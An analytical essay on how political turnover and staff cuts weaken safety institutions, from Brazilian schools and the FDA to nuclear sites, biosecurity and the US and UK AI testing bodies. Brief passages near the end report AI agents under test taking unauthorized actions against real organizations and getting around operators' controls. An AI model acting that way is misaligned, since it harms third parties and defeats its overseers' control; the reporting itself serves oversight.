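Some of these contracts concern safety. Removing hazardous substances accounts for 6.6% of the Environmental Protection Agency's contracts. Inspecting a plant resembles supervising a large contract, because much depends on how closely an official looks and how many awkward questions they ask. But an average loss of 6% is modest, and a safety inspector may care enough about preventing deaths to work equally hard under any president.

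### When a new party replaces the staff

In Brazil, a new mayor's party can replace local staff from managers down. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where the ruling party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won. Ganguli used the same method to study the Soros grants, with a cutoff in the number of papers published instead of votes.

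The working paper *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption* reports that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party, and that the hiring took place within the first few months. A year after the election, pupils in the towns that had changed party scored lower on standardized tests, by about 0.08 standard deviations in fourth grade and 0.05 in eighth, according to the American Economic Association's *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022). A fourth-grader in the middle of a group of 100 would drop about three places.

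Local schools that the town did not run were unaffected. The new party is therefore unlikely to have harmed children in some general way, such as by damaging the local economy, and the evidence suggests that the upheaval in the municipal service was the cause. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with only minor differences in the calculations.

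When Akhtari and colleagues presented their research in 2018, they noted that a new party could cause a loss of know-how but might also break the hold of entrenched officials. In Brazilian schools, the loss outweighed the benefit, at least after one year. But new people might improve a regulator that has grown too close to the companies it inspects, just as Soviet genetics benefited when Khrushchev fell and Lysenko lost his protector.

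Spenkuch and colleagues' result also gives some support to politicians who want more control over their officials, because it suggests that officials who share the president's party do slightly better work. The researchers acknowledge that protecting the civil service from politics has a drawback. But replacing the other officials might not be worthwhile, because the new staff would have to learn the job first.

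The United States now faces that trade-off in practice. In June 2026 President Trump removed job protections from nearly 8,000 career posts that influence policy, fewer than the 50,000 once expected (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*, 2026). People in these posts can no longer appeal against dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (McKenzie, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*, 2026). By September the State Department was looking for more posts to reclassify as at-will (Heckman, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*, 2026), and the union AFSCME had won a preliminary ruling against a “loyalty question” on federal job applications (AFSCME, 2026).

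In the order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, the White House argues that voters can govern themselves only if a president can remove such officials for misconduct or poor performance. But at a safety agency, an official who reports an unwelcome fault can look disloyal, and a manager who wants to be rid of that person can cite poor performance. Earlier governments wanted such powers too, and a manual for Richard Nixon's appointees advised them to tell an unwanted career executive, with no witnesses in the room, that he had to go. Spenkuch and colleagues found that presidents barely changed the party balance of the career service, and they credit its protections for that stability. Those protections applied throughout the years they studied, so the finding may not hold for the converted posts.

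### Polarization

Polarization could make each of these steps worse. If the parties disagree more, officials have more reason to resent a president of the other party, and the president has more reason to distrust them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the health department's chief spokesman, a political appointee, accused the government's disease-control agency of sedition. Spenkuch and colleagues' data allow a rough test of whether this hostility had spread to ordinary officials. The gap in cost overruns was almost the same around the transition from Obama to Trump as around the one from Bush to Obama, although American politics had become more bitter in between. Two transitions are too few for a firm conclusion, and the result may not apply to work more contentious than buying services, such as fighting a pandemic.

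According to the Center for Effective Government, presidents take far longer to nominate agency leaders than they did in the late twentieth century, and the Senate takes far longer to confirm them. Any delay polarization causes in safety laws is harder to measure, because nobody can count the laws a less divided legislature would have passed. The 2026 budget is mixed evidence, since Congress let the government shut down but also protected most science funding.

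A regulator also needs the public to believe its warnings. In American surveys since the pandemic, Republicans expressed much less confidence in scientists than Democrats did, although most people in both parties still expressed at least a fair amount. This gap may matter most when a safety agency asks people to do something difficult, such as leaving their homes after an accident. If half the country saw the agency as the other party's tool, it would have trouble persuading them, even if its science was good.

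### A drug regulator that lost a fifth of its reviewers

Contracts and school tests are only loosely comparable to safety work. No published study appears to measure errors, delays or inspections at a drug, aviation or nuclear regulator after political turnover. The question is pressing because the US nuclear security agency has lost staff and the government's AI testing centre has changed leaders. The closest evidence is the recent record of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines are safe and effective enough to sell.

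The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lost a fifth of its review staff in 2025, according to Gingery's *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025* (2026). BioPharma Dive counted five directors of its main drug review centre since January 2025, and reported that the agency was struggling to replace experienced reviewers. The FDA still met nearly all its deadlines for the 53 new drugs it approved in 2025, according to an Endpoints News analysis described by a consultancy, The FDA Group, in *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026).

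This is the best evidence that a safety regulator can lose many people and keep working, but it has two weaknesses. The analysis covers only drugs that the agency approved, so it would leave out a drug still waiting past its deadline at the end of the year. BioSpace's *FDA misses another deadline amid staff exodus, structural disruptions* describes one such missed deadline, around the time officials with more than twenty years' experience were leaving. Reviews also take most of a year, so reviewers who later left had probably done much of the work on drugs approved early in 2025.

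A regulator can meet its deadlines without reviewing applications carefully. If a fifth of the staff leave and applications arrive at the same rate, each remaining reviewer has 25% more work, and the regulator has to spend less time on each review or on other work to keep to its timetable. An older study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, described in the Harvard Gazette, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. Carpenter was studying time pressure, not staff losses, and some of those drugs may have reached the deadline because they were difficult cases.

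Former officials are more worried about which people left than how many. Precision Medicine Online's *Former FDA Officials Express Concerns Around Remaining Expertise, Political Influence at Agency* reports that Richard Pazdur, who used to oversee cancer drugs at the FDA, expected the loss of qualified people to profoundly affect decisions about new ways to judge whether a drug works. Janet Woodcock, another former FDA leader, feared that approvals would slow as expertise dwindled. Routine applications could go through on time for years while decisions on unusual ones, which need the most judgment, got worse.

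Someone could test this by comparing the FDA divisions that lost many reviewers with those that lost few, and counting how many of each division's drugs later needed new safety warnings or left the market. Such problems often take years to appear, so the comparison probably wouldn't be useful before about 2030.

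## Nuclear and biological safety programmes under strain

A drug regulator that loses reviewers can approve fewer drugs until it hires replacements, but nuclear material and stored pathogens need constant guarding because they stay dangerous even when unattended. The collapse of the Soviet Union created this problem on the largest scale.

### Weapons scientists without pay

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. It also left hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, either of which can fuel a bomb, and thousands of scientists who knew how to use them.

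Soviet nuclear security had relied mainly on controlling people. Weapons workers lived in closed cities, the secret police watched them, and hardly anyone could travel abroad or meet a buyer. Managers tracked the nuclear material much less closely. The Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, wrote off about 3% of its uranium as an ordinary production loss. In 1992 an engineer there, Leonid Smirnov, wasted less than the allowance and took the difference home, 50 to 70 grams at a time, until he had about 1.5 kilograms. A simple bomb needs roughly 15 times as much. He later told the American television programme *Frontline* that he had wanted to buy household goods such as a refrigerator. Nobody at the plant noticed the theft, and police found the uranium by accident when they arrested Smirnov along with neighbours who had stolen some batteries.

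The state had also stopped paying people reliably. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk in the Urals, killed himself after months in which he could not pay his staff.

Complete warheads were kept more secure than loose material, and no government has confirmed the theft of a warhead. The army had brought all the smaller, tactical weapons back to Russia by May 1992. Warheads are also much easier to account for because guards can count them, whereas 50 missing grams of powder look like a measurement error.

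Foreign governments helped pay to repair these programmes. In late 1991 the US Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. In 1994 American specialists flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for some two dozen bombs, out of a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia.

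In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research at their own institutes. It also funded biologists, including some at Vector, the Siberian institute that is one of two places in the world officially allowed to keep smallpox virus. The centre did not begin work until 1994, a year after George Soros's emergency grants had reached thousands of other scientists.

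For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists to test whether Western grants affected their willingness to work for such states. About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but those who had received Russian grants were not.

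Money alone does not seem to explain the difference, because the Russian grants did not help. Western grants may have been larger, or they may have given scientists foreign colleagues whose respect they did not want to lose. The winners may also have already preferred the West, since the grants were not awarded at random. Ball and Gerber had no cutoff like the one Ganguli used to compare nearly identical applicants, so their result is weaker evidence than hers that grants changed behaviour.

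Experts who consider a job may also never take it, but a weapons programme may need only a few of them. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported that a foreign expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002 and had probably helped with work on explosives. He had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme.

Both programmes depended on good relations between governments. After annexing Crimea, Russia ended most joint work on securing its nuclear material around the end of 2014, and it left the science centre in 2015. By then the Russian state could pay its own guards, so foreign help had at least lasted through the most dangerous years.

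### A nuclear plant on the front line

Russian forces seized Europe's largest nuclear power plant, Zaporizhzhia in southern Ukraine, in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. The plant no longer generates electricity but still needs it to run the pumps that cool its nuclear fuel, which keeps producing heat after a reactor stops (Reuters, *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link*, 2026).

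Ten power lines served the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant before the war. By early 2024 only one still worked, and the plant had lost all outside power eight times in 18 months. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called this unprecedented in the history of nuclear energy, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA's *Update 348* recorded the 15th loss on 26 April 2026. By late November the plant was relying on its emergency generators for the 28th time, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). It had lost outside power 13 times in seven months, compared with 15 times in the previous 50 months.

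The number of times the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant has lost off-site power is a crude measure of danger, because the outages vary so much in length. The one in April lasted about an hour, while another in autumn 2025 went on for four weeks before repairs could start (Arms Control Association, *Russia, Ukraine Agree to Repairs at Zaporizhzhia*, 2025).

Two safeguards have held. The first was the diesel generators, which started automatically. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2025) describes eight running during the long outage, with nine in reserve and three under maintenance, and staff rotating them so that none ran for too long. The second was that the reactors had been shut down for over three years by the time of the outage, so their fuel had cooled. The IAEA insists that nobody restart any reactor while the plant remains in danger.

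None of the first 27 outages ended in a nuclear accident, but that is limited evidence that the risk is low. If every outage had carried a 1-in-50 chance of disaster, the plant would still have had a 58% chance of getting through all 27. The true risk is probably far lower because the fuel is cool.

Maintenance has suffered more visibly. In early 2024 the plant suspended almost all scheduled preventive work on its safety equipment until workers could reconnect a backup line. Two years later it could switch off its main line for essential repairs only because the backup had been restored the day before, as the IAEA (2026) reported in March. Engineers can't take apart one of two safeguards while the other is broken, so equipment can decay for months without an accident to draw attention to it.

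The repairs have often been delayed by fighting rather than by a lack of skill or parts. During the long outage the plant reportedly had the staff and spare parts to mend its line, but nearby shelling kept the repair crews away. The IAEA has responded by negotiating local ceasefires. By February 2026 four of them had allowed five repairs, according to the IAEA, and in November it was trying to arrange a ninth ceasefire. These deals are a rare case of two warring governments cooperating on safety, probably because neither wants a radiation leak near its own troops.

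The plant's specialists are harder to assess. Grossi told the Kyiv Independent (2026) in April that the plant was "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown," but running the reactors again would require many more trained operators. In July the IAEA condemned the reported killing of the chief engineer as an attack on the plant and its management, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026).

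Nobody with clear legal authority over the plant can enforce a decision there. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) explains that the agency follows a UN General Assembly resolution under which Russia's claimed annexation of the region has no validity. Ukraine's regulator therefore remains responsible for the plant under international law, but Russia controls the site. The IAEA's permanent team at the plant can observe, report and negotiate but cannot give orders. As with the engineers and the weakening dam, people can know about the danger in detail while no official is able to act on it.

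The war also threatens the plants Ukraine still runs, which need a working grid. In late 2025, the IAEA inspected more than ten substations over 12 days and found the grid in its worst condition since the agency began monitoring substations in September 2024. The UK government's *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* (2026) describes the resulting risk as far beyond anything the plants' designers had planned for. The UK is Ukraine's ally and has a reason to stress Russian responsibility, but the IAEA's findings support Britain's concern.

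### Fogbank

The United States lost the ability to make an important nuclear weapons material without any war or collapse of its government. The material, code-named Fogbank, is classified and is used in several American warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 until 1989 and then shut the production line. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

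The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Trying to recover it delayed the refurbishment by about a year and cost an extra $69 million.

The new workers eventually followed the old process closely, but the product was still not good enough. In 2009 the Los Alamos laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explained that one of the old ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes from the 1980s might have left it out.

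Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without writing it down, or without being able to put it into words. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on it so heavily that the ability could partly disappear if designers stopped working and trained no successors. Fogbank is a harder case than the ones they had in mind, because nobody knew the vital fact, which was part of a routine and was lost when the routine stopped.

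A stable country can therefore lose skills by not using them, and it can take a long time to notice. The gap at Y-12 became obvious only when somebody tried to make Fogbank again. Political upheaval would add to the problem by scattering skilled people all at once, before they could train anyone. The United States recovered the process because it had money, samples of the old material and enough time, all of which a country at war might lack.

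Fogbank is a weapon component, so the case applies to safety only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for skills that staff might not practise for twenty years, such as judging whether a damaged reactor can be reopened.

### Staff cuts in the United States

Y-12 belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons. Contractors do most of the work, and federal employees check it. In February 2025 the Trump administration fired about 300 of those employees, then rushed to rehire many of them (Flatoff, 2025, *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired*). GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (October 2026) found that the workforce had shrunk by 11.9% since its peak, mainly because the agency hired very few people while others retired or resigned. The agency had also halted its workforce planning in response to presidential directives.

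The agency had exemptions from the hiring freeze, and its appropriation for salaries and expenses rose from $475 million to $525 million. But over four quarters it hired 35 people while 256 left, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a blog's detailed summary of the audit. Of those who left, 112 had accepted a government offer of paid leave before departure. In the studies of research grants, people left because funding stopped, whereas this agency had the money and lost staff because of political instructions.

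The Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up nuclear waste, lost a much larger share of its staff.

| Federal staff | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA, all staff | 1,991 | 1,755 | −12% |
| NNSA, mission-critical occupations | 983 | 849 | −14% |
| NNSA, environment, safety and health office | 79 | 60 | −24% |
| Environmental Management, all staff | 1,272 | 856 | −33% |

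NNSA thus lost safety staff at about twice the agency's average rate. At one unnamed field office, the number of staff who oversee security fell by about 40%. Agency officials told GAO that the reductions had forced them to scale back some oversight, including that of nuclear material security (Newhouse 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*). This is among the clearest official evidence that political decisions in a stable democracy reduced safety-critical work.

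GAO did not find that any material had gone missing. Contractors' guards still protect the sites, and the lost federal staff provided a second check on them. Federal oversight was already thin before the cuts. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) found the agency struggling to recruit and keep skilled people when about 1,800 federal employees oversaw 55,000 contractors, or about 31 each. By 2026 the ratio was about 40 each, though part of that increase came from growth in the contractors' workforce rather than from the cuts.

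In 2025 an agency spokesperson told reporters that the staff reductions "remain manageable", according to USA Today's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*. Marvin Adams, who had run the agency's weapons programmes until that January, worried mainly that understaffing would delay warheads. By 2026 officials hoped that technology, including AI, would make up for lost staff, but they conceded to GAO that too few employees knew how to use AI and that secrecy rules restricted its use in classified work.

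The effects of staff shortages are better documented at the clean-up office, which GAO had studied before the cuts. In 2024, when 17% of the office's posts were vacant, GAO concluded that workforce problems had already contributed to delays, cost overruns and accidents. By the end of fiscal year 2025, 45% of its posts were vacant, and nearly half of the vacancies were in critical roles such as nuclear safety specialists, according to GAO.

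On-site safety representatives were about as short-staffed as the rest of the office. Government Executive (2026) reports that 44% of their posts were empty. The Carlsbad office in New Mexico had none filled, and Los Alamos had one. Carlsbad oversees the underground store for waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. In 2014 a drum that workers at Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent burst there, and the store stopped accepting waste for about three years. Staffing was much better at the time, so full staffing does not guarantee safety, but the accident was the kind of problem these representatives are there to catch.

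The office planned to hire about 174 people in 2026, but even if nobody else left, it would still be about a fifth smaller than before. The Exchange Monitor also reports a GAO warning from Hanford, a large former plutonium site in Washington state, that new hires have difficulty replacing the knowledge of experienced staff. More than a third of the office's remaining staff will be eligible to retire by 2030, which leaves few years for them to train successors.

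### Biodefence in the White House

No single American agency is responsible for biosecurity, so the work depends heavily on people who coordinate between agencies. By the end of Joe Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people doing this. The team shrank quickly after Donald Trump returned in January 2025, and at times nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, August 2026). Those who filled in included a part-timer from the research organization RAND and a junior fellow without a security clearance.

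The delay in rules for screening DNA orders may be the clearest consequence of this instability. Companies sell made-to-order DNA, which a customer could use to build a dangerous virus. A 2024 policy would have pushed sellers to screen their buyers. Trump told officials to replace it by August 2025, but a year after that deadline they had not published a replacement. Experts widely regard this screening as a basic defence, and AI systems that help with biology make it more important.

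The White House replied that the old policy was inadequate and technically limited, despite the number of staff who had worked on it, and that the administration was strengthening it. It did not answer questions about the staff cuts. Its criticism may be right, but it doesn't explain why the replacement was late. The delay could be due to a small team, disagreement over what the rule should require, or the subject being a low priority until 2026.

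The evidence about staffing comes from four former officials who spoke anonymously. Three had worked for both Biden and Trump, which makes party loyalty a less likely motive, though people who lose influence often think poorly of their successors. One scientist who served under both presidents said that continuity suffers at every change of president, and that this transition was especially disruptive for biosecurity.

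Part of the damage was reversible. The White House had removed all the staff from its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. But the rebuilt office had to hire people and learn who does what in other agencies during an outbreak. Some work also continued outside government. In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft described how they had used AI to design thousands of digital versions of toxins that existing screening missed, and then patched the gaps. Companies can improve screening tools while the official rule is missing, but sellers can choose not to use them.

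### What case reports leave out

Auditors and journalists mostly write about safety programmes when something has gone wrong or seems about to. Suppose 100 programmes go through a political upheaval and 10 later have a serious failure, compared with 8 of 100 undisturbed programmes. The upheaval would then have caused only about 2 of the 10 failures. But someone who collects reports on the disturbed programmes will find 10 failures, each with a plausible account of how the upheaval led to the accident, and few reports on the 90 that coped. Case reports can show how a failure happened, but not how often upheaval leads to one.

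The cases here have the same bias toward visible disruption. An army occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant, and GAO examined NNSA's workforce after presidential directives had begun to shrink it. A ministry whose inspectors kept working through a coup would be just as informative, but reporters would seldom cover it.

Records of near misses can understate the danger, because the people who would record them are often the people who leave. If a site has 20 security lapses a year and inspectors catch half, the record shows 10. If cuts then double the lapses to 40 and leave too few inspectors to catch more than a quarter, the record still shows 10. Smirnov's thefts would have left no trace in the plant's books if police had not discovered them while looking for batteries.

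Power losses at Zaporizhzhia are unusually well recorded because an international team lives at the site and reports each one. This makes the plant look worse compared with places where nobody counts them.

Staff cuts at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) could provide a better test, because its field offices lost very different shares of their staff, such as about 21% in Nevada and 15% at Y-12. Inspectors from outside those offices could compare how many security faults they found at each site before and after the cuts. They would have to search equally hard everywhere, and the results would probably be secret.

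## Government AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

Governments began testing advanced AI in late 2023, when Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute. Both countries have since changed governing party and removed "safety" from their institute's name. The British institute still publishes its findings, but as of December 2026 the American one had apparently not released an assessment of an AI model in more than four months.

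### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute was set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. Its staff look for dangerous abilities in new AI models, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for weaknesses in the models' safeguards. No law requires developers to cooperate, so the work depends on voluntary agreements. According to a March presentation (NIST, 2026), developers give testers access to models before and after release, and waive their usual terms of service so that testers can try to defeat the safeguards. Testers share the results with the developer in confidence.

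The first threat to the US AI Safety Institute came in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts were aimed at people on probation, typically those in their first year, and most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Cuts made this way threaten any young safety body, whatever the government thinks of its work. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, had announced two weeks earlier that she was leaving.

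The Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its official tasks, which now include testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, comparing American AI with that of rival countries, and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

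In 2026 the centre lost two directors in three months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over later that month and resigned in July. An official said his appointment was "always intended to be temporary", according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in his own post for about three weeks, became acting head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent head within weeks, but the centre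 still didn't have one in November.

By October, CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name didn't change the testing, but complying with such orders takes staff time. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's leaders pushing employees to change the agency's communications and computer systems quickly.

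### The halt in public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

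The reported reason was national security. Officials worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A public ranking of the models best at breaking into networks could help attackers. The centre was to keep testing and share its results with other agencies, but some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

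The pause was only partial. On 17 July the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and six days later it and the British institute jointly published one of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it without the maker's supervision, and Kimi K3 was due for open-weight release within days. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software for breaking into computers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts.

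The centre's choice of what to publish after June fits the nationality of the developers better than the danger of the models. If the aim were only to keep attackers from learning which models would help them, these seem the wrong reports to publish, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, whereas a company can refuse a suspicious customer. The White House's 2025 plan for AI had specifically called for evaluations of Chinese models, to be published where appropriate. Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the joint report also used American models for comparison but didn't name them. On one test of writing attack software, the American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%.

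There are reasonable grounds for treating the two groups differently, but they don't require the centre to withhold findings on whether a model's safeguards work, which customers and other governments also need to know. The strongest American models took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none, so details about the American models might be more useful to an attacker. Developers also let the centre examine unreleased products on the understanding that some findings stay private.

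Budd (2026), a Republican senator from the president's own party, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He supported giving the NSA a role, but argued that open findings help outside researchers and show how far Chinese models lag behind. Both of the assessments he cited were of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The public therefore probably lost less from the pause in the kind of reports it was used to seeing than in reports on American models that the centre might have published later.

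### Closer to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story from the news site The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, so the move at least partly completed an arrangement the department had accepted.

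On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect the staff still there. Critics feared that the White House would soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

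The hopeful view has some support, because the centre had little influence where it was. Transformer reports that its staff apparently tested one of Anthropic's most powerful models days before the government used export controls to block Mythos and a second model, Fable. But the centre was only peripherally involved in that decision, which resulted from a struggle between senior officials and business leaders with access to the president. Testers who report to the White House would at least be closer to the people making such decisions.

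The White House removed one of the centre's directors, partly because of his former employer, and White House officials helped to stop the centre's public reports. Under an informal arrangement, outsiders also can't tell who saw a finding before it came out, or who changed it. The centre could easily become more influential and less independent. In November, the Associated Press still put its budget at $10 million a year.

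### What the centre still produces

The centre has continued to publish guidance on how to test AI systems and handle accidents, so the Associated Press went too far in also reporting that it had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of its AI news does show no assessment of a particular model after the Kimi K3 report in July. The list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 report, but the centre's own page also showed no newer assessment in late November.

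NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), issued in October, recommends ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. It covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets around its operator's controls. Such behaviour is close to the central concern of alignment research, and that summer AI agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests. The last two practices advise companies to notify the government and to share information publicly.

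Later that month Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released the first product of its partnership with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. The best answered roughly 67% correctly, and models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway. The government chose the subject, but it is unclear how much of the work the centre's own staff did. The partnership was agreed in February 2025, so the benchmark took 20 months, during which the centre changed its name twice and its leadership three times.

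On 24 November the centre asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with an AI system than without it (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The work is useful because good uplift studies are difficult and matter a great deal for judging the risk of biological weapons.

The centre has also gained access to models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the agreements without explanation, but the companies did not publicly withdraw. The centre may therefore be testing more models than before while telling the public less about them. Developers and officials can still act on private results,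 but independent researchers can't check them and buyers can't use them.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute also began in late 2023, under a Conservative government, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would no longer work on social questions such as bias and AI-generated disinformation. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became its interim director.

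The British institute has far more money than the American centre. The Associated Press says the centre's $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much as the centre, which implies just under $90 million. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts about $15 million for the centre in 2026, adding half of a two-year loan of $10 million to the $10 million from Congress.

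| | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with the loan | roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | fewer than a third as many as the British institute | more than three times as many as the centre |
| Leadership | two directors left in 2026, then an acting head | interim director appointed in September 2025 |
| Legal power over developers | none | none |
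| Model assessments published since June 2026 | GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 jointly | Kimi K3 jointly |

According to Transformer's figures, the British institute has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee. The extra money could pay for higher salaries, which help a government compete with AI companies for staff, or for more computing power to run tests.

The British institute publishes more than model assessments, so the two institutes are less equal than they appear in the last row of the table. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of its tests on leading models. UK AISI has also released software for determining when testers have run enough trials, and a report on a failure of its own, in which AI agents under test took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Since it could publish that report, it is probably also fairly free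 to publish reports on other people's accidents.

The British institute's findings are also more visible in developers' own documents. According to Transformer, the safety documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from the American centre. The American testers may have reported theirs privately, as their agreements allow. But the British institute has similar agreements and describes close collaborations with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, so confidentiality alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

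### Money, secrecy or turnover

A small budget can explain why the American centre found and published less than the British institute, but not why the centre's reports stopped in June 2026, when the loan had just increased its budget.

The departures don't explain the instruction to stop publishing well either, because it came while Fall was in charge, six weeks before his resignation was announced on 20 July. The GLM-5.2 report came out three days before that announcement and the Kimi K3 report three days after it, so the testers evidently finished their work during the change in leadership. Britain's institute kept publishing under an interim director.

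The direct cause was an order from above. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that by August the government's new arrangements for testing AI were largely confidential. An abrupt change in what a body may do is a form of institutional instability, so the case is evidence that such instability can harm safety work. It is poor evidence that changing directors does, because the same order could have come without any change of director, and frequent changes would not have silenced a centre that was free to publish.

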